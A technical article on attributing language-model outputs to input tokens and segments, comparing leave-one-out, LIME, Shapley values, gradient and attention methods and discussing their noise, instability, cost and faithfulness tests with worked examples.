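# Token-level and segment-level attribution for language models: noise, instability, cost and faithfulness

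## How a language model's output is attributed to its input tokens

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling rule picks one, the model appends it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Input attribution methods try to trace this answer back to the prompt by giving each part of the prompt an attribution score, which is meant to express how much that part influenced the output. A heatmap shows these scores as colours laid over the text.

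In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe additions to Captum, an open-source explanation library, and use them to test whether worked examples in a prompt help. They gave a model four labelled reviews, followed by an enthusiastic film review to label as positive or negative. All four examples received negative scores, meaning that each made the model less sure of "Positive". Surprisingly, the most negative score, about −0.28, went to the only positive review among them.

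In an invented example, the context reads: "Ana was born in Oslo. She studied engineering there. In 2019 she moved to Lima. She works for a shipping company." The question is where Ana lives now, and the model answers "Lima". For simplicity, each word here is treated as one token. Real tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can split a word into several. Miglani and colleagues give the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may cut into "sp" and "ending", so that one word has two scores.

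### The target score and the heatmap

Attribution needs a single number to explain, and a piece of text is not a number. The usual choice for this target score is the log-probability of the output that the model actually gave:

$$S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $n$ output tokens, and $y_{<t}$ are the output tokens before it. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and the further it falls below 0, the less likely the output. With the full context, the model gives "Lima" a log-probability of −0.2, or a probability of about 0.82. The method alters the input and measures how probable the original output remains, without generating a new one.

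Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use this sum, while Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide it by the length of the output. For a given output, the division scales all scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Access to log-probabilities is a bigger obstacle. They are easy to read from a model that runs locally, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, but a chatbot or a vendor's interface may return only text. In that case, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer each altered input and use the similarity between the new answer and the original as the target score. They still recommend log-probability wherever it is available.

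The choice of target can reverse the sign of a score. Miglani and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and explained the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores sum to about −0.07, so a single score for all three hobbies would nearly hide the city's influence.

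Captum's heatmap is a grid, with the prompt along the top, the output down the left side and one score in each cell. Other maps colour the prompt once for the whole output. Admoni and colleagues show words that raise the target score in orange and words that lower it in blue. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question to which the model answers "windy", the words "sails" and "windy" stand out. A heatmap can be unreadable even when its scores are valid. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) found that standard plotting software garbled the word labels in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian almost completely.

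### Scoring tokens by removing them

The simplest method is leave-one-out. It removes one token, computes the target score again, and records the fall:

$$\phi_i = S(x) - S(x_{-i})$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of token $i$ and $x_{-i}$ is the input without it. When "Lima" disappears from the third sentence, the log-probability of the answer "Lima" drops from −0.2 to −3.2. The score is −0.2 − (−3.2) = 3.0. In terms of probability, the answer has gone from 0.82 to 0.04 and become about twenty times less likely. Removing "engineering" might change nothing, for a score of 0. Removing "Oslo", the rival answer, might raise the log-probability to −0.1, and "Oslo" would then score −0.1.

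A token can be removed by deleting it and closing the gap, by putting a mask or padding token in its place, or by substituting another word. Miglani and colleagues point out that taking "Palm" out of "Palm Coast" no longer leaves the name of a real Florida city, and they recommend replacing the whole name with one of the same kind, such as "Seattle". Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a single replacement. They average the probability of the response over every vocabulary token that could fill the position, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it there given the rest of the prompt. Their score is the log-probability of the response with the actual token minus the log of this average.

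Leave-one-out tests each token against an otherwise complete prompt, and so it can miss tokens that work together or stand in for one another. If a fifth sentence repeated that Ana lives in Lima, deleting either mention alone might hardly matter. Surrogate regression gets around this by removing several tokens at once. The best-known version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers. It makes many copies of the input with random tokens missing, computes the target score of each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which tokens are present:

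$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{j} \pi(z^{(j)})\Big(S(x^{(j)}) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i^{(j)}\Big)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

In copy $j$, $z_i^{(j)}$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight $\pi$ is usually larger for copies closer to the original, and the penalty $\lambda R(w)$ keeps the linear model simple. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution score of token $i$. Copies that contain "Lima" will mostly score well whatever else they lack, so "Lima" gets a large coefficient. Admoni and colleagues drew 500 altered copies per explanation. The copies are sampled at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of LIME, treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the scores.

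Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The tokens are the players here, and the target score is the payoff. Imagine adding the tokens back one at a time in random order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the target score at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[S(T \cup \{i\}) - S(T)\big]$$

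$N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens, $T$ runs over every subset of $N$ that does not contain token $i$, and $S(T)$ is the target score when only the tokens in $T$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $T$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all $d$ tokens.

In a two-token example of Shapley values, only "moved" and "Lima" vary and the rest of the input stays fixed. The log-probability of the answer is −5.0 with neither token, −3.2 with "moved" alone, −1.2 with "Lima" alone and −0.2 with both. "Lima" raises the log-probability by 3.8 if it is added first and by 3.0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.4. For "moved", the increases are 1.8 and 1.0, so its Shapley value is 1.4. The two values sum to 4.8, the full increase from −5.0 to −0.2. Leave-one-out would give "Lima" 3.0 and "moved" 1.0, leaving 0.8 of that increase unassigned.

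The number of subsets doubles with every added token, so in practice software samples random orders or uses KernelSHAP, which fits a regression like LIME's with specific weights. KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values when the regression covers every subset, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods.

### Scoring tokens from inside the model

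Anyone who holds the model's weights can skip the removals. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the rate at which the target score would change if one of those numbers moved slightly. This rate is the gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k} e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

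where $e_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. A single backward pass through the model yields the scores of all tokens.

Gradient times input can understate a feature's contribution because a gradient describes the function only near the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The curve has flattened by $x = 1$, where its slope is about 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives $x$ a score of about 0.034, although $x$ is responsible for the entire rise.

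Integrated gradients repair this by collecting the slope along the whole way from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the real input:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k (e_{ik} - e'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $e'$ is the baseline, often all zeros or the embedding of a padding token, and $\alpha$ moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the flattening curve, the integral gives 0.993, the full rise. In general, the scores sum to the difference in target score between the input and the baseline, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change along it. Software approximates the integral by averaging over a few dozen or a few hundred points. Admoni and colleagues used 25 points.

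Attention weights are the last candidate, and the cheapest, because the model computes them anyway. In each attention layer, the position that is about to produce the next token has a query vector $q$, and each token it can draw on has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, write the weight on token $i$ as

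$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the length of the vectors and the softmax turns the raw products into positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer then outputs the mixture $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. This looks like a finished heatmap, but $\lambda_i$ records only how much of $v_i$ enters the mixture. A large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, and later layers may ignore what does arrive. The target score does not appear in the formula either, so the weights at that position are the same whether one wants to explain "Lima" or "Oslo". Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that quite different attention weights can yield nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention may still be one plausible explanation among several, depending on what one expects an explanation to do.

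### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and agreement

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what actually influenced the model. Plausibility is how reasonable the scores look to a person. Stability is how little the scores change when someone reruns the explanation or alters the input in ways that should not matter. Agreement is the extent to which different attribution methods pick the same units for the same output. None of these properties is evidence for any of the others.

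Stability is the easiest to have for nothing. A map that always marks the first word of the prompt is perfectly stable and useless. Sarpong and Commey give a formal version of the property, under which there must be a constant $L$ such that

$$\lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert \le L\, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

for any two inputs. The first-word map satisfies this with $L = 0$, the best possible value. Real methods can come uncomfortably close. Adebayo and colleagues, whose experiment the survey recounts, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values and found that the maps from one gradient-based method, guided backpropagation, looked much the same as before. Those maps could hardly have been about what the classifiers had learned.

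A faithful map may also look wrong to a reader. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 92.4% accuracy. LIME exposed a quirk of the dataset that made the task far easier than it would be in the real world. Someone who expected the map to highlight religious vocabulary might have dismissed it, though the fault was in the classifier. Readers may also prefer a map that is no more faithful than another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners, who judged maps built on a text-similarity target to be more faithful than maps built on log-probability, although automated tests had shown no such advantage. The participants reported their perception of the maps, which is a measure of plausibility.

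Two attributions can disagree even when each is correct for the baseline it uses. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) give each feature half the credit, while from the baseline (1, 0) they give all of it to the second feature. Agreement does not establish faithfulness either, since two methods that both mark the first word agree completely even if the model did not rely on that word. Admoni and colleagues trained models so that an answer and its written explanation would draw on the same input tokens. The improvement carried over to new subject areas, but not from one attribution method to another.

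### The removal test

The true influences on a language model's answer are unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The standard procedure is to delete the input units in order of attribution score, highest first, and measure how fast the target score falls. It should fall quickly if the highest-scored units are the ones the model relied on.

Suppose one map of the Ana prompt ranks "Lima" first and "moved" second. Deleting "Lima" lowers the log-probability from −0.2 to −3.2, and deleting "moved" as well lowers it to −5.0, a total fall of 4.8. If another map ranks "Ana" and "was" highest, deleting both might lower the log-probability only to −0.3, a fall of 0.1. Plotting the fall against the share of text deleted gives a perturbation curve, and the area under it summarises the map in one number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure this area over the first 20% of tokens, and for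 one summarisation model they report 14.7 for their variant of LIME and 14.1 for leave-one-out. This deletion test is called comprehensiveness. A companion test, called sufficiency, deletes everything except the top-scored units, which should preserve the output if the map is good. The deletion test is still in everyday use. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares integrated gradients, attention and other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens that each ranks highest.

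The test is biased toward methods that resemble it. If it removes tokens the same way leave-one-out does, no method can beat leave-one-out at the first step, because leave-one-out's top token is by definition the one whose removal lowers the target score most. The results also depend on which target score is used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated maps with three target scores, and for two of the three, maps generally did best under the score that had produced them.

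Deleting tokens leaves text of a kind the model rarely saw in training. If what remains is "In 2019 she to", a drop in log-probability may reflect the broken sentence as much as the lost evidence. For classifiers, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on the depleted inputs so that they resemble its training data, but this requires a full training run for every point on the deletion curve. A less drastic option is to blank out token embeddings at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan found that a method whose scores average 0.6 then keeps about 60% of the tokens, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20%, so the first may look better simply because more text survived. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share. After that correction, their own gradient-based method did well when the test removed high-scored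 tokens, but no method dominated when the test kept them.

A low score or a narrow win on the removal test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, so the method ranked best by one measure could be ranked worst by another. A firmer test is possible when researchers can control which words the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues trained text classifiers on data containing a known shortcut word, confirmed that the classifiers used it, then checked whether each attribution method ranked that word near the top.

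Heatmaps over tokens often mark irrelevant words, shift when nothing relevant has changed, and take many model runs to compute. One proposed remedy is to score segments, such as phrases, sentences or paragraphs, as single units. Segment scores may need less computation, be more stable or be more faithful to the model, but having one of these advantages does not imply having the others.

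## Why irrelevant tokens receive high scores

Noise is attribution score on units that did not influence the output. If $I$ is the set of tokens without influence, noise as a share of the whole heatmap is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

The absolute values keep errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Suppose a map of the Ana prompt gives "Lima" 3.0, "moved" 1.0 and each of the other 19 words of the context 0.1, and that none of those 19 mattered. Noise then accounts for 1.9 of the total score of 5.9, or 32%, but the right two words still rank highest, so a reader would pick them out.

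### Attention that settles on uninformative tokens

Some of the noise in attention maps comes from the softmax, which makes the weights at each position sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to that position. In trained models, much of the surplus weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50% of all attention, even when it only marks the start of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, since attention in these models runs only backward. This makes the first token a natural place for the surplus weight to go.

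In experiments reported in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models trained without a start marker still formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first. In models trained with the marker, deleting it removed the sink and made performance much worse. The marker is irrelevant in the sense that it holds no information about Ana, but models trained with it need it to work well. An attention map that highlights the marker therefore reflects how the model works, but doesn't help explain why the answer was "Lima".

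Attention sinks also form in translation models. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) measured how the decoder of NLLB-200 attends to the source sentence. For four African languages, tokens without content took 83 to 91% of that attention. Nearly all of that share went to the end-of-sentence marker, while punctuation took only about 3%. These percentages may not apply to chatbots, which usually have no separate source sentence. Mutisya and Mugane set the weights of these tokens to zero and rescaled the rest, which removes them from the attention map without changing the unit of attribution.

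Combining layers can make attribution scores even noisier. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace every path from a prompt token to the output. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* that this accumulates many weak signals, because influence fades over long distances and the internal vectors of different tokens grow alike in deep layers. Their own method instead takes the strongest attention weight that any head gives to a token in each layer and multiplies these maxima across layers. They tested both methods on 350 questions whose answers appeared in a passage, measuring how well each ranked the answer's tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. Random scores reached 0.113, rollout 0.147 and the new method 0.601.

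### Gradients that swing between nearby inputs

Besides the flattening described earlier, raw gradients suffer from what *Layer-wise Target Propagation* calls shattering, in which the gradient can differ sharply between inputs that are almost the same. Suppose a token affects the target score only through a tiny ripple, $g(x) = 0.01 \sin(1000x)$. The ripple never changes the target score by more than 0.02, but its slope, $10\cos(1000x)$, can swing from 10 to −10 when $x$ moves by about 0.003. A method that scores tokens by the size of the gradient could give this token a score of 10, while a token with a steady slope of 1 and a far larger effect gets a score of 1.

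The same paper compares several methods on identical tokens, taken from questions about a passage. Its summary measure combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and higher is better. The plain gradient scored −3.27, no better than chance, since random scores reached 1.75. Gradient times input reached 29.15 and integrated gradients 61.61. The paper's own method, which carries the answer's vector backward through a simplified version of the model, reached 74.78.

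Average attention also did well in this test, scoring 72.40 despite its sinks. This is probably because the test masked only tokens in the passage, so a start marker at the beginning of the prompt could not be masked in their place. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, average attention fell to 11.53 and integrated gradients to 11.12, compared with 30.17 for the paper's method.

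### Fixed totals and split words

Rescaling scores to a fixed total creates noise when the scored tokens have little effect on the output. Suppose the question after the Ana context asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" from memory, and no sentence about Ana matters. If software rescales the context scores to sum to 1, the heatmap looks as busy as before. Attention weights have this problem even without rescaling, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

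The totals of integrated gradients and Shapley values mean more because they equal a real difference in target score. Exact Shapley values also give zero to any token that never changes the target score. But the total covers every difference between the prompt and a blank, including the fact that the prompt is grammatical English. Words such as "is" and "the" can receive part of the total for that reason, which is noise to a reader who wants to know why the model chose "Lima". A correct total also doesn't guarantee correct parts, since 5 can be the sum of 5 and 0 or of 20 and −15. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* gives up the exact total to get more robust gradients, and its scores still did better than integrated gradients in the tests above.

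Splitting words into tokens adds another source of noise. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a prompt in which the irrelevant word "earplugs" becomes the tokens "ear", "pl" and "ugs". Removing "pl" leaves "earugs", and the target score may change because of the garbled spelling even if earplugs have nothing to do with the answer. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds up the scores of a word's tokens before selecting the most important words. This gives one score per word, but it also adds up the tokens' errors.

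### The needle-in-a-haystack test

To measure noise, researchers need text they can assume had no influence. Zhang et al. (NeurIPS 2025) adapted an existing test of whether models can find a fact in a long text. The input begins with a system prompt telling the model to answer briefly. Next comes a long passage on an unrelated subject, which contains a secret message: "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'." The input ends with a question about the password.

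The researchers first made sure that the model answered correctly. They then computed attribution scores for the output token "Yin", rescaled them to sum to 1, and calculated the hit ratio:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on system prompt, secret message and question}}{\text{total score}}$$

Everything outside these three regions counts as noise, so a perfect map has a hit ratio of 1. They placed the message at depths from 10% to 90% of the context and averaged the results. For comparison, they included a map that scores every token equally.

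The paper's abstract says it tested seven existing methods, but its introduction says six. The chart for Llama-2-7B, the main model, shows seven: gradient norm, gradient times input, attention rollout, TokenSHAP, TDD, AtMan and AT2. The results table omits rollout, which explains the count of six. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and TDD converts the model's internal states into predictions over the vocabulary. AtMan weakens the attention to tokens and measures the effect, while AT2 uses removals to learn how much weight to give each attention head.

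The shortest context length is also unclear, because the description and the chart start at 500 tokens, but the discussion refers to a shortest context of 100 tokens, at which over half of the score already fell on irrelevant text. At 1,000 tokens on Llama-2-7B, the hit ratios in the table ranged from 11.5% for gradient norm to 21.2% for AT2. At 4,000 tokens, AT2's ratio had dropped to 6.6%, and gradient times input had a ratio of 1.7%, just below the 1.9% that equal scores would give.

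In tests with 10,000 tokens on Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, no existing method placed more than 5.6% of its score on the relevant regions. By this measure, at least 94% of each method's score was noise. In a heatmap that AT2 produced at 1,000 tokens, some of the noise falls on punctuation and frequent words such as "the", "is" and "of". *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) also describes hidden biases in attribution methods toward certain words and positions.

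### Misplaced score and wrong rankings

The hit ratio already sums token scores over whole regions, and the irrelevant region still holds 94% or more of the total. Grouping the same scores by paragraph would therefore leave the misplaced score in irrelevant text. The hit ratio alone is not enough to conclude that token scores are useless in long prompts or that larger units would fix them.

Summing token scores can make the ranking worse. For AT2 on Mistral at 10,000 tokens, the hit ratio implies that a relevant token holds about 0.078% of the score on average and an irrelevant one about 0.0095%. At these averages, the 17-token secret message in the printed example would total about 1.3%, and an irrelevant paragraph of 200 tokens would rank above it with about 1.9%.

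The individual tokens, however, come out in the right order on average. If 100 relevant tokens among 10,000 hold only 10% of the score, each still averages about 11 times as much as an irrelevant token. In general, if $h$ is the hit ratio and $p$ is the share of tokens that are relevant, this advantage is

$$A = \frac{h/p}{(1-h)/(1-p)}$$

The equal-score map's hit ratio equals $p$, the share of relevant tokens. On Mistral this was 7.2% at 1,000 tokens and 0.72% at 10,000, or about 72 relevant tokens in both cases. The advantages below are calculated from the hit ratios that Zhang and colleagues report. The last row is their method, attention bias optimization.

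| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Advantage, 1,000 tokens | Advantage, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
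| Attention bias optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Every hit ratio falls as the prompt grows, while the advantage of a relevant token rises for every real method. Hit ratios fall because the number of irrelevant tokens grows faster than their average score shrinks. Results are worse on Llama-2-7B, where AtMan's advantage drops from 5.7 at 3,000 tokens to 2.4 at 4,000, perhaps because the prompt is approaching the model's 4,096-token limit.

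An average can also mask bad errors at the top of the ranking. If only 1% of the roughly 9,900 irrelevant tokens get very high scores, they outnumber the 72 relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking itself. On questions that required reading long documents, they deleted the lowest-scored tokens first and checked whether the model could still answer. With half of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 81.2% with AT2's ranking, 79.6% with gradient norm's and 45.5% with the equal-score baseline. With 90% deleted, the figures were 56.0%, 41.0% and 3.6% respectively. Methods that misplace most of their score can therefore still be useful for choosing which half of a document to delete. They are much less reliable for picking out the few tokens that matter. With 95% deleted, accuracy fell to 36.2% for AT2 and 10.1% for gradient norm.

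### Does the filler really have no influence?

Zhang and colleagues treat the filler as irrelevant because of how they built the prompt. A correct answer shows that the filler did not change which token was most probable, but the filler may still have changed that token's probability, which is what attribution explains.

Attention gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that the dot product for one relevant token is 5 higher than for every other token. Among 100 tokens, the softmax gives the relevant one a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 99)$, or 60%. Among 10,000 tokens, its weight is only 1.5%. Each irrelevant token has little effect, but together they dilute the attention on the password. Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Veličković and colleagues on this effect, called softmax dispersion. A real model has many attention heads and may counteract the effect, so its size in this test is unknown.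 If the filler does lower the probability of "Yin", a faithful map should give the filler a negative total score, which a hit ratio would count as an error.

Irrelevant tokens may also matter because they affect where relevant ones appear. When Zhang and colleagues hid three contradictory passwords in one prompt, the model consistently preferred the first.

The relevant regions are defined too broadly, which can inflate the methods' hit ratios. The whole system prompt counts as relevant, although an instruction to answer briefly may do little to make "Yin" likelier than another short word. The system prompt also comes first, where attention sinks form, so an attention-based method can score hits on the first token for reasons unrelated to the password. The hit ratio is a reasonable way to detect noise, but the exact percentage depends on which tokens count as relevant.

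### Token methods that reduce the noise

The prompt with three passwords also led to attention bias optimization. Zhang and colleagues added a positive number, a bias, to the attention products for the second password before the softmax. As the bias grew, the probability of that password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer switched to it. The method turns this around and searches for the biases that make a given output likely. Each prompt token $i$ gets one bias $\alpha_i$, which applies in all layers and attention heads, and the search minimises

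$$-\log p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards biases that raise the probability of the output token $y$. In the second, $\sigma$ maps each bias to a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty $\lambda$ discourages large biases on tokens that do not raise that probability. After 50 to 200 rounds of adjustment, the biases serve as the attribution scores.

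Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement of 10 to 30% in accuracy. For one-token answers, their table shows hit ratios 7.5 to 25 percentage points above the best existing method, depending on the model and the length. At 10,000 tokens, the new method's hit ratio is about 15%, close to three times that of the best rival on both models. It still places about 85% of its score on the filler. It also ranks tokens better. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly, against 36.2% with AT2. The method starts from random biases, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs and examples.

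A large bias marks a token that would make the output more likely if the model attended to it more, but the model may not have relied on that token in the first place. In one of the paper's applications, a model got a word problem wrong because it had overlooked the word "remaining", and a bias on that word corrected the answer. Biasing neglected words chosen by hand corrected 45 of 50 such errors. The biases worked because the model had not used those words properly. When the target is the answer the model actually gave, the tokens that would help and the tokens it used will often be the same, but the method cannot guarantee this.

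Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, start from the weakness of gradients. The function $f(x) = x^2$ has a slope of 0 at $x = 0$, so a gradient assigns $x$ no influence there, although moving $x$ to 1 changes the result by 1. The second derivative, which measures how the slope itself changes, is 2 and reveals the effect. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. HETA gives token $i$ the score

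$$\phi_i = M_i\,(\beta H_i + \gamma K_i)$$

where $H_i$ estimates the second-order sensitivity to the token, and $K_i$ measures how far the model's predictions shift when the token is masked. The factor $M_i$ traces attention from the token to the output and also takes account of the size of its value vectors. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5 in the experiments.

Pramanik and colleagues built their own distractor test from 2,000 texts. In one example, a sentence about a woman returning to her village precedes a passage on photosynthesis and a question about it. The measure is the total score on relevant words in the science passage minus the total score on the story. Integrated gradients and attention rollout scored below zero on all four models, while HETA scored highest. HETA's reported values are puzzling because they run from 4.25 to 5.10, although the scores on each text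 supposedly sum to 1, which would limit the measure to at most 1. The relevant passage always comes second, so the test would also reward a method that simply favours recent text. Two language models chose the relevant words, so the test partly measures plausibility.

Deleting a token breaks the text, which causes noise in the scores. Noiser avoids this by slightly disturbing each token's embedding instead. For each token, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues find the largest amount of random noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. They then add the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and record how far the output's probability falls. On sentences with an irrelevant remark in the middle, Noiser gave the remark a lower score than the best rival method did. In a test of factual completions, the average faithfulness score was 1.81 with the noise limited in this way and 1.09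 with unscaled noise.

Those faithfulness scores come from the random-blanking test, whose bias makes them hard to compare across methods. HETA's large advantage on standard benchmarks was measured with the same kind of test. Noiser did less well when another language model had to guess the output from only the highest-scoring half of the words. The model guessed correctly for 45% of the samples with Noiser and 51% with occlusion, a close relative of leave-one-out.

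Much of the noise that people blame on tokens comes from the attribution method. The new methods still score individual tokens, so their gains must come from how they compute the scores. The clearest cases are the two ways of combining the same attention weights, which scored 0.147 and 0.601, and the gradient methods, which ranged from below chance to 61.61 on the same passages.

The number of units also affects the hit ratio. At 10,000 tokens on Mistral, attention bias optimization gives an irrelevant token only about 4% of the score of a relevant one, but the combined scores of the 9,928 irrelevant tokens outweigh those of the 72 relevant ones. Dividing the same prompt into 100 segments, three of them relevant, and scoring each segment afresh with the same 4% error would raise the hit ratio from 15% to about 44%, although the individual scores would be no more accurate. A higher hit ratio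 for segments is therefore weak evidence that segment scores are more faithful.

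## Why the same output can get different heatmaps

Two heatmaps of the same output can differ for four reasons. The attribution method may draw random samples, which change with each run. Someone may have edited the input without changing its meaning or the prediction. The model may have been retrained from a different random seed. The heatmaps may also come from different attribution methods.

To compare two heatmaps, many studies list the top 25% of tokens from each and compute the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A value of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0.5 means they share two-thirds of their tokens. Two random heatmaps would score about 0.14.

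### Rerunning the method on the same input

Leave-one-out and integrated gradients don't use random sampling, so a rerun returns nearly the same scores. Small differences remain because a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order of the additions. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities can therefore shift slightly between identical runs, even when the generated text is the same. They enforce deterministic settings to avoid this, which slows the runs somewhat.

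Sampling methods vary much more. In the earlier two-token example, the Shapley value of "Lima" was the average of 3.8 and 3.0, so a single random order is always off by 0.4. An average over several orders comes closer because high and low draws partly cancel. If each draw has variance $\sigma^2$ and the draws are independent, their variances add, and the sum of $n$ draws has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

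$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{typical error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$, the typical error is 0.2 after 4 sampled orders, 0.1 after 16 and 0.04 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and each one requires additional model runs.

LIME's error also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of altered copies. Suppose each copy keeps each word with probability one half. The coefficient of "Lima" is then roughly the average target score of the copies that contain "Lima" minus the average of those that don't. Each average is over about $n/2$ copies, so the difference has a typical error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of target scores within each group. The regression's error is somewhat smaller because it accounts for the other words, but it shrinks at the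 same rate.

These errors are most likely to change the order of words with similar scores. Suppose two words have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and $\sigma$ is 1 for each. With 100 independent draws per word, a rerun puts them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. With 1,000 draws, this happens about 13% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. A word with a true score of 3 would rank above both even with 100 draws. Long texts tend to have more words with nearly equal scores, so they should need more samples for a stable ranking.

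Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this for LIME on classifiers built from three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They used three datasets: IMDB, with film reviews averaging 230 tokens; S2D, with symptom descriptions averaging 29 tokens, to be matched to one of 21 diagnoses; and GB, with texts of about 11 tokens, to be classified for gender bias. They varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with one made from LIME's default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0% on S2D, 82.0% on GB and 71.5% on IMDB. On IMDB, even slight changes in the number of samples produced significantly different explanations below about 4,000 samples. Above that, extra samples made less and less difference.

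That comparison changes both the number of samples and the random draw. Burger and colleagues also reran LIME on the same IMDB reviews with the same classifier, using 4,500 samples per explanation. Only 82 to 83% of the top five words appeared again. They leave the cause of LIME's instability open, but the kind of sampling error derived above would produce this pattern.

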